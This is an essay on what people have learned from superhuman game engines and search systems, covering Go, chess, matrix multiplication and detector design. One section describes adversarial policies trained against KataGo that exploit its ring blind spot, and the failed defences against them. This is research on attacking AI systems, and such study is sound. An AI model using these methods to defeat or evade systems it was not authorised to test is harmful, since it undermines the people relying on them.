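People may be able to use a strategy after seeing a machine play it, even if no human had thought of it before. In that case, the strategy was undiscovered but not beyond human understanding. Go is a good game for studying this distinction because professionals have trained with superhuman engines since 2017, and databases record their moves from before and after that change.

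### Did professionals get better?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they had KataGo pick its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after either choice. The quality of the human move is

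100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

with both win rates in per cent. A player who finds KataGo's move scores 100. If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's own choice gives 48%, the player scores 96.

Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. After the engines arrived, these novel moves came earlier in the game and improved by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.6 for other moves. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves on average, and the difference shrank to 0.09 points.

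Shin and colleagues suggest that the engines improved human play partly by encouraging people to try novel moves. But any direct effect of this kind is small in their data. Only one of the first 60 moves in a game counts as novel, so novel moves account for about 3% of the total improvement.

Better evidence that the engines themselves improved human play comes from Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), whose *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. Play hardly improved after AlphaGo's victory, when people could see only the moves it had chosen. Marked improvement began after October 2017, when the open-source engine Leela Zero came out. Players could then enter any position and see the engine's candidate moves, its estimated win rate for each, and its predicted continuation of the game.

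South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, and players who were serving had little access to engines. They showed no lasting improvement, perhaps partly because they also played in at most one tournament a month and presumably practised less. But military service can't explain why everyone else started to improve soon after Leela Zero appeared.

### Better judgement or better memory?

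In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, who plays Go competitively, draws a much bleaker conclusion from the same research. On this view, professionals have mostly memorised the joseki (standard corner sequences) that engines play most often, and play no better once the memorised moves run out.

The 2023 study had tried to rule this out. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the improvement remained when the researchers removed those moves. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though nearly every game has left all recorded sequences by move 21. It even rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

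tuesdaybornwhale objects that these tests suit chess better than Go. Chess players memorise whole positions, while Go players memorise each corner separately, so a board can be new as a whole and familiar in every part. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the position became new at move 7, but by move 36 neither player had made a move that they hadn't memorised for that part of the board. There are also often more than ten early moves that an engine rates about equally. A player may have memorised several of them, so a move that differs from the engine's first choice can still come from memory.

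A separate study supports this objection. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, analysed the first eight alternating moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular sequence of the engine era had almost never appeared before 2017, then rose to 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose to 37%, after years at 8–13%. Players also spent less time on these sequences and more on the later part of the game, as we would expect if they had memorised the sequences.

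The claim that play has not improved after the opening is weaker. tuesdaybornwhale reads the 2021 study as showing that the gains stop at move 60, but that study numbers each player's moves separately. It found gains in each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 moves of a game that lasts 216 on average. The 2023 study numbers both players' moves together and reports gains only up to move 50. The two results are hard to reconcile, perhaps because the studies used different engines and different groups of players. If the gains continue to move 100, memorised corner sequences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the fighting has usually spread well beyond the corners by then.

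Win rates are also a poor way to detect improvement late in the game. A player with a 10% chance of winning cannot lose 15 percentage points, however bad the next move is. If better openings now leave games closer at move 100, a mistake of the same size lowers the win rate more than it used to. Professionals could then have become somewhat better at the middle of the game without any improvement in their scores.

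The measured gain in the opening is small, worth only about one point on the board. An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points over the 30 moves each player makes. According to tuesdaybornwhale, one extra point of compensation for White at the start raises an engine's estimate of White's chances by nearly as much, from 44% to 60%. KataGo's developer, David Wu, thinks small opening advantages matter a lot between top engines but much less between people, whose later mistakes are bigger.

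Professionals play the opening better than they used to. Some of the improvement is surely memorization, and the studies can't show how much of it is understanding.

### What entered professional Go

The best-known new habit is the early corner invasion. Players often begin a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from both edges. The opponent can invade on the 3-3 point, diagonally behind that stone, and usually survives there. The invader takes the corner but leaves the other player with a wall of stones facing the open board. Players used to think this wall gave the other player too much early in the game. Engines invade early, and professionals now do the same.

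Strong players had known about this invasion for generations and rejected it, so it is a better example of misjudgement than move 37, which professionals doubted only briefly. In the terms used for game programs, their search already included the move, but their evaluation of it was too low. They corrected the mistake within a few years of seeing engines play the invasion.

Engines also tend to leave sequences unfinished. In the corner invasion, for example, they often omit the final exchanges, which would make the wall stronger, and play elsewhere. In a 2026 interview with Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse calls this the real lesson of the engines' openings. For any standard sequence, some arrangement of the rest of the board makes it right to stop partway. A player who starts several sequences and leaves each at the right moment can lead an opponent into normal replies that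 work badly together.

Morse thinks that top professionals now rely less on long memorised sequences and more on principles, although they still have to learn a few complicated sequences move by move. This may be compatible with the seemingly opposite finding by Choi and colleagues, who looked at only the first eight moves in each corner. Players may have come to begin corner sequences in similar ways while still differing over when to stop.

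The strongest players changed the most. By 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of the sequences started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for players in the bottom tenth. Engines don't explain their moves, and Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players can get more from them because strong players are better at working out why a move is good and how to follow it up. The strongest players might also spend more time with engines, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

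A strong amateur, replying to Henrik Karlsson's essay on this research, describes how a player can learn from an engine that gives no reasons. Suppose the engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, but its predicted line of play doesn't include that refutation. The player can play the refutation and see how the engine responds. The refutation may fail because of one nearby stone, and the player then knows what to look for next time. This only works for someone strong enough to choose useful moves to test and interpret the responses. It also fits the timing of the improvement, since nobody could test moves this way with AlphaGo's game records.

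Karlsson suspects that reasons matter even less than this. Perhaps players improved because they saw huge numbers of good moves, including ones their old rules of thumb had kept them from considering, and absorbed the patterns.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this kind of learning directly in chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they looked inside AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They had first described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

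1. Extraction: AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a set of weights on the network's internal numbers that gives each position in the preferred line a higher total than the matching position in a rejected line. (If the plan works by avoiding something, the total has to be lower instead.) They kept as many of the weights as possible at zero and treated each such set as a concept.
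2. Teachability: they found positions in which the concept seemed to guide AlphaZero's plan. They then took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained it on some of the positions, tested it on the others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
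3. Novelty: they compared the network's internal numbers for AlphaZero's games with those for games by human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately. This removed another 27.1%.

The third step shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games, so someone may already have had the idea.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to find the best move in each puzzle. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, without an explanation or a name for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

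| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If we treat the puzzles as independent, a change this large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, so they did not deliberately make the second test easier.

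It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, or took both tests without studying anything in between. After seeing a dozen or more of its solutions, a grandmaster might have realised only that the answer was usually a quiet, unnatural-looking move, and started to look for one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. They did make the comparison with random positions when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, and training on the concept worked better. That supports the idea that the concepts can be taught to another network of the same kind, but doesn't show that people can learn them.

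One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. The grandmaster brought a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking a Black pawn to attack it from h6, and only then retreated it to e3. AlphaZero used the extra move to lure the pawn to h6, where it weakens the king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points of material for 6, and calmly continue developing its pieces. White is better in the resulting position, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

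The grandmaster missed this idea and all the others for the same concept in the first test, then solved two out of four in the second. Another puzzle for the concept depends on an equally quiet queen move. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain that the move stops a black knight from reaching a strong square, protects a pawn and prepares a later pawn advance. Explaining a move's pros and cons in this way counts as understanding it. But Schut and colleagues can't say exactly what the two puzzles have in common, or why AlphaZero's network treats them as examples of one concept.

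### Judgement that people can't put into words

Wu expects human intuition to change in much the same way. If professionals now find an exchange like move 37 more natural than they did in 2016, he thinks this is mostly because they have practised with engines and against other people who use them, rather than because anyone gave them reasons. He considers the engines' fast, consistent feedback on ordinary mistakes more valuable than any particular new strategy.

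Reasons may be hard to extract from the programs as well. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers represented these concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may use ideas that people lack, or they may discard information that the network no longer needs for choosing a move.

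Top Go professionals say they don't understand all of the engines' moves, even after years of daily study. One of them told *MIT Technology Review* that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension" (quoted in towforce, 2026, *Article*). Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, chooses the same move as an engine a little over 37% of the time. Many of his other moves may be nearly as good, so the figure does not measure how much he has learned.

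In a 2026 match against KataGo, Shin Jinseo started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won two games out of three. With the same handicap, professionals had won only about 10% of casual games against another top engine, FineArt, at a minute per move. Morse told Lantz that in the second game Shin Jinseo steered into a very complicated corner sequence and played it perfectly, because he had memorised KataGo's answers. The sequence also filled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third game by 11.5 points, so he had given back only about 7 points of his head start, some of them on purpose to keep the game simple. KataGo was not using the settings that make it play more aggressively in handicap games, so the result probably overstates his strength somewhat.

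In Morse's opinion, Shin Jinseo calculated better than KataGo in all three games but judged the resulting positions less accurately. He might follow two very different lines, see that he would be ahead by 7 to 9 points in both, and have no way to tell which was better. His failure of understanding is much milder than that of grandmasters studying the longest tablebase wins, who can't see the point of most moves. Shin Jinseo can explain what each line achieves and would probably approve of either. But according to Morse, the human player may lose a fifth of a point with each such choice, and the losses add up.

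## Where do superhuman programs still go wrong?

According to Morse's interview with Lantz, Shin Jinseo has told viewers in commentaries on his own games that a move KataGo recommends is one of its errors and that a different move is correct. In 2016, Yudkowsky argued that nobody should expect to be able to correct a truly superhuman player this way. He uses the term "instrumental efficiency" for the property that would make such corrections impossible.

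Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always achieves its goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. Such an agent can still make mistakes, but you can't predict them systematically. People used to explain the moves of early chess programs by their habits, such as moving the queen too much. Yudkowsky says these explanations failed as the programs improved, and the only one that still worked was that a program played a move because it led to a win.

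After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky concluded it was probably "superhuman with bugs". He also suspected that programs may stay partly superhuman for longer than he had thought, with flaws that a person can still find, understand and sometimes use to win. He thought chess programs were already past this stage. According to the more cautious Arbital entry, some chess moves that look like mistakes really are mistakes, and chess programs are efficient only relative to an ordinary person, not to a grandmaster with hours to think.

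### A trap for KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested KataGo by training another program solely to beat it. This attacker began with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched further. An engine's search normally assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the engine itself does. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

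The first attacker exploited a flaw that had little to do with strategy. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass too early, while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of the next thousand games.

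A second attacker was trained against the corrected KataGo, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It found a much more serious weakness that the original KataGo also had.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacking program loses to amateurs, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a weakness specific to that program.

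Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, explains the trap in *Game analysis*, a commentary on sample games. In Go, a player captures a whole group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game, this took from move 74 to move 189. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find, but it didn't play them and lost by 83.5 points.

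KataGo usually rates its winning chances above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. In another sample game, its estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, rose above 99% at move 254 and was below 1% again at move 266, seven moves before the attacker captured the ring. A longer search helps somewhat, as the table shows, but in some positions KataGo still missed the right move after a billion simulations.

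Pelrine learned the trap from the attacking program's game records and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. He and others have also beaten several other leading engines this way. The trap worked less widely for the program that discovered it, which won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

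### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trap was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker more training, and its win rate rose to 47% against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

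Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer, Wu, had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might have avoided the problem.

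| Defence | New attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on trap positions, December 2023 network | Uses a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Training on trap positions, May 2024 network | Builds a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
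| Transformer | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "different trick", the attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The other attackers in the table all use rings, and differ in the ring's shape or what lies inside it. People barely notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, but a network trained to resist one version often loses to the next.

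The defences did make the attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games when its opponent used 4,096 simulations. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But each attacker in the arms race needed far less computing than KataGo's own training, and people could still carry out several of the attacks by hand.

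Morse told Lantz in August 2026 that the well-known versions of the trap no longer work, because KataGo has trained on them. He believes that many other weaknesses remain, most of them harder for people to understand. The networks that Tseng and colleagues tested had also learned to resist the known attacks, but new attackers still beat them. So even if Morse is right about the trap, a newly trained attacker might still beat today's KataGo.

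### Does the trap count for or against the argument?

KataGo was clearly not instrumentally efficient relative to anyone who knew about the trap. They could predict its mistake a hundred moves ahead, and a beginner could have pointed out a better move. This also counts against premise 2, that stronger planners judge their options better. KataGo judges ordinary positions better than a professional but trap positions worse than a beginner, probably because self-play almost never produces them. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

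But a program, not a person, found the trap, by searching for whatever would beat KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo constantly for about three years after its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. The winning strategy was not one that humans used, and it looked like terrible Go, which is what premise 1 describes. People could easily understand it afterwards, so it is evidence that they fail to foresee such plans, but not that they can't evaluate them.

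KataGo became less efficient in 2022 without changing, because efficiency depends on what the observer knows. People already knew that it was weak in some large fights, but even professionals could not have predicted in 2021 the mistake that turned out to be its worst weakness. An attacker of this kind also needs a fixed copy of its opponent that can play as many games as the attacker needs. Pelrine did not need a copy himself, but he could learn from an attacker that had used one.

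The four-step argument doesn't require efficiency. A planner with serious blind spots can still find plans that people miss, as the attacker did. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, one commenter objects that efficiency amounts to being smarter in every way, while a system that is smarter in only some ways could raise the same safety problems. The person replying concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. Efficiency matters more when someone wants to rule out a particular plan because they can think of a better one. That inference can fail, as it did when KataGo lost games it could have won with a move that a beginner would have found.

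### How far from perfect play?

Even the best programs are imperfect. With perfect play from both sides, either the same colour would win every game or every game would be a draw. But Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when a top Go engine plays itself, Black wins some games and White wins others. At least one side must therefore be making mistakes.

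Nobody can compute perfect play for a whole game of Go, but near the end the board sometimes splits into regions that no longer affect one another. An exact solver can then analyse each region separately and compare how much a move in each is worth. This is much faster than searching every order of moves across the whole board, and it can solve endgames of more than 60 moves.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to check KataGo's play. They started with 22 problems that the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe had published in 1994. White can win each problem by half a point, but often only one or two moves work. KataGo's policy alone chose a winning move 58% of the time, and a search of 100 simulations raised this to 74%. Searching further did not reliably help, even with a thousand times as many simulations. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning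 move after a short search but a losing one after a longer search.

In another problem, which people had solved by mathematical analysis, only one move wins. KataGo's policy gave this move a prior of about 10%, high enough for the search to examine it early. But even with exact rules and 200,000 simulations, far more than it normally uses, KataGo preferred a losing move and put its chance of winning at only 30–34%. It failed because its value estimates could not distinguish the winning move from the losing ones.

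The problems are deliberately difficult. Husna and Müller also made an easier set from positions that came up as the solver played out some of the problems perfectly. Starting from these, KataGo kept its win against the solver 90.8% of the time. On 371 positions from simplified versions of one problem, it found a correct move 99.7% of the time with a short search. When it did make mistakes, it often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere, and Haque and colleagues say its policy puts too much weight on capturing. This is the kind of explanation that Yudkowsky thought no longer worked for superhuman programs, although confirming it here takes an exact solver.

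In chess, Haque and colleagues compared Leela with the endgame tablebases. A short search corrected most, but not all, of the mistakes its policy made on its own. In one endgame with four or five pieces, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's policy ranked the drawing move highest, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to change that choice.

Mistakes of this kind may lose very few points over a whole game. Morse estimates that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than 14 points, roughly the value of one full move at the start, and probably by no more than about 7. He bases this on how narrowly the top engines beat one another. But engines trained by similar methods can share the same errors, so close games between them don't prove that they all play almost perfectly. Before 2022, several engines shared the ring weakness, and games between them had not revealed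 it. Morse's estimate is therefore a better guide to ordinary positions than to how badly KataGo can go wrong.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

When Shin played KataGo in July 2026, he placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point for moving later, compared with about 7 in an even game. Engines estimated that he started 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

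The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking. In the second game, this gave it about 50 minutes of nearly five hours of play. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* says that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which are sold for home computers. That article is an automatically generated brief, so the hardware is less certain than the time limits.

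| Game | Result | Change in Shin's lead of 18.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (17 July) | KataGo won by resignation | Lost all of it |
| 2 (19 July) | Shin won by 4.5 points | Lost 14 points |
| 3 (21 July) | Shin won by 11.5 points | Lost 7 points |

KataGo's first move in the first game was a very unusual approach to a corner. Morse says Shin took it as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him rather than the best moves, and played too defensively. Later Shin felt he had to make up for this and started a fight in the centre, which he lost. He resigned after 245 moves (이, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 2026). But KataGo was not set to exploit weaker opponents, and Morse can't explain why it chose that move. Shin's assumption that the move had a clever purpose may have harmed him more than the move itself.

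In the second game, Shin's memorised corner sequence worked as planned, but KataGo still started a serious fight in the middle of the game. Shin said afterwards that for a time he thought he was losing. In the third game, he avoided major fights, built a large area from the top of the board into the centre, and checked the score repeatedly during the endgame.

People had already beaten KataGo with the ring trap when Shin defeated it, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to do so. Shin's achievement was to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, without the trap, from a position in which professionals usually lose.

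The match organisers left KataGo's handicap mode off. Its developers had trained this mode by having a version that ran many simulations play against one that ran few. The stronger side learned to make aggressive moves that only an opponent that searches deeply could answer. On a Go forum, Wu, writing as lightvector, said that KataGo in this mode no longer starts games with large handicaps by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, although it still tends to play those invasions in even games. He suggested that the invasions may settle the position too quickly and make the game too easy for a weaker player. The organisers may turn the mode on next year and let KataGo calculate during Shin's time, while keeping the handicap at two stones.

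### What a head start is worth

An engine's estimate that the player with two extra stones has a 99% chance of winning assumes that both sides will play about as well as the engine. FineArt wins about 90% of its games against human professionals when it gives them two stones, so its skill is worth about two stones against most professionals under fast time limits. Shin, who had hours to think and faced a weakened program, won two out of three games with two extra stones. Three games are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the result reflects the time limits and the program's settings as well as Shin's strength.

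A stronger player can recover from a lost position only if the opponent makes mistakes, so it has to choose moves that this particular opponent is likely to answer badly. To do this, it needs a model of the opponent as well as the rules. KataGo's handicap mode is a crude model of a weaker opponent. Without it, KataGo had no way of knowing that Shin had memorised a sequence that would normally be extremely difficult to play. By contrast, the attacker in Wang and colleagues' experiment played Go badly but predicted KataGo's replies very well, and it could win even after giving up a huge early lead.

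In chess, too, a computer's ability to hold out with less material can depend on its opponent not knowing how to win. A computer defending with a rook against a queen held out against grandmasters, but not against Peter Leko once he had worked out the method.

Shin could also use his lead to make the game easier. Each time he settled part of the board, KataGo had fewer places to start something he could not calculate, and his lead was large enough to give up a point or two for this. Morse points out that losing only 7 points in the third game would have made even a game without a handicap close, but doubts that Shin could have done this. In an even game, he would have had no points to spare for simplifying and might have had to enter the fights he avoided.

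## Does search find unfamiliar solutions outside games?

Some problems in mathematics and engineering resemble closed games because a program can propose a solution and a calculation or simulation can score it. Discoveries in these problems are easier to judge because there is no opponent. Lee Sedol's move 78 succeeded because AlphaGo answered it badly, but an algorithm that gets the right answer in fewer steps doesn't depend on anyone's mistake.

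### Matrix multiplication as a game

Much computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven but needs more additions. The method also works when each entry is itself a large matrix, and it then saves time because large matrices take much longer to multiply than to add.

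A smaller example shows how a calculation can use fewer multiplications. Suppose you need ac, bd and the sum ad + bc. The obvious way takes four multiplications. But (a + b)(c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd, so you can get ad + bc by calculating that product and subtracting ac and bd, which you need anyway. This takes only three multiplications. The trick may be hard to think of, but it is easy to check by expanding the brackets.

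In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues turned the search for faster algorithms into a single-player game for AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program based on AlphaZero.

1. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, which records the products that each entry of the answer needs. For 4 × 4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 entries.
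2. Each move chooses one multiplication and the entries of the answer that will use its result. The program subtracts the contribution of this multiplication from the table.
3. Each move costs a point. The game ends when the table contains only zeros or the player reaches a limit on the number of moves, with a further penalty for anything left in the table.

If every entry in the table reaches zero, the moves add up to the original table, so they form a correct algorithm with one multiplication per move. The rules guarantee this regardless of how AlphaTensor selects its moves.

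AlphaTensor uses Monte Carlo tree search with a policy and a value. The value estimates how many more moves the table will need. Most versions of the game offer more than 10^12 possible moves at each step, too many for the policy to assign each one a prior probability, so the network samples some moves and the search considers only those.

Breaking a given table down into a few moves is very hard, but it is easy to pick some moves at random and add them up to make a table. Fawzi and colleagues used this to generate as many practice tables as they wanted, each with a known solution. Training on these tables together with AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone.

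AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and improved on the best known methods for several matrix sizes. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where only the remainder after division by 2 counts. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

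AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 different ways to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic. After half a century of work, people had known only one, based on Strassen's method. The researchers also learned from AlphaTensor's solutions for one special type of matrix. They noticed a pattern in its methods for small sizes, extended it to every size and proved that the result works.

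### Changing programs instead of choosing moves

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, keeps a collection of computer programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A language model changes some of the better programs. An evaluator, usually written by the user, then scores the new versions, and the high-scoring ones become the starting point for further changes. If the task is to pack circles into a square, for example, the evaluator can check that no circles overlap and measure how much of the square they cover.

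In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. It also works for ordinary numbers, whereas AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications does not. Hassabis calls this AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment". The comparison slightly undersells AlphaEvolve's result, because anyone can count the multiplications and check the algebra, while people rely on stronger engines to judge move 37.

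The evaluator is not always so easy to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only by seeing early results. Unlike in Go, where the rules define winning in advance, the experts had to work out what counted as success as they went along, and the search was useful only once they had done so.

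### Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space caused by an event such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure these waves by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. Physicists have improved the design for decades, but Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that they have explored only about ten fundamentally different layouts in sixty years.

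Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) calculate in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that a laser and ten mirrors or beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, even before varying the distances or how much light each mirror lets through. To search so many layouts, they started with a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable properties. A mirror that lets all the light through is effectively absent, so adjusting these properties can turn the grid into very different detectors, including LIGO's own design.

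The researchers' program, Urania, starts with thousands of such grids and makes small changes to their numbers that improve a simulated score. It favours better designs when choosing what to work on next, but sometimes returns to a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It also tries to remove parts that make no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found at least 50 designs that beat the comparison design in simulation.

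That comparison was demanding. The researchers used Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, and first tuned more than 50 of its settings for each type of signal, so a new design could beat it only by having a better layout.

| Signal | Frequencies | Best gain over original Voyager | Best gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
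| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| After neutron stars merge | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

These are the largest gains in sensitivity at any frequency in the range. The tuning matters because, in the low-frequency row, most of the apparent gain came from adjusting the human design. For signals from merged neutron stars, the average gain over the tuned design was a factor of 4.1. A detector with that gain could pick up the same event from 4.1 times as far away, so it would cover about 69 times the volume of space.

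The designs depend on the simulation and on how the researchers scored them. Physicists caught two problems because they knew what the score was supposed to measure. With fewer than 100 test frequencies, Urania found useless designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies, so the researchers scored each design at 100. The main comparison also left out the noise that heat causes in the mirrors. When the researchers calculated this noise for simplified versions of the designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths, so they ran the optimisation again with a minimum length of five metres instead of ten centimetres.

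### What the physicists made of the designs

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, one of the three researchers, describes the first designs as a mess that people could not understand. Even after the team cleaned them up, he says, he would have called one ridiculous if a student had proposed it. It took months to understand how the design worked. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre loop before measuring it, apparently using a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. Adhikari thinks LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start if its builders had known this. That gain is much smaller than those in the table, which are for specialised designs compared with a detector that does not exist yet.

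Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. Most of the designs they examined feed each arm with its own laser instead of splitting the light from one, and the general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The design for merged neutron stars was the least intuitive of the three. To make it simple enough to explain, the researchers accepted a version with half the sensitivity of Urania's design, which would cover an eighth of the volume of space.

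Nobody has built these detectors, but another team has built an experiment designed by earlier software from Krenn's group. The task was to link two particles of light that had never met, so that measuring one reveals something about the other. Physicists had known a way to do this since 1993. The software proposed a simpler arrangement that looked nothing like it, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine he had been convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team in China reported that the experiment had succeeded.

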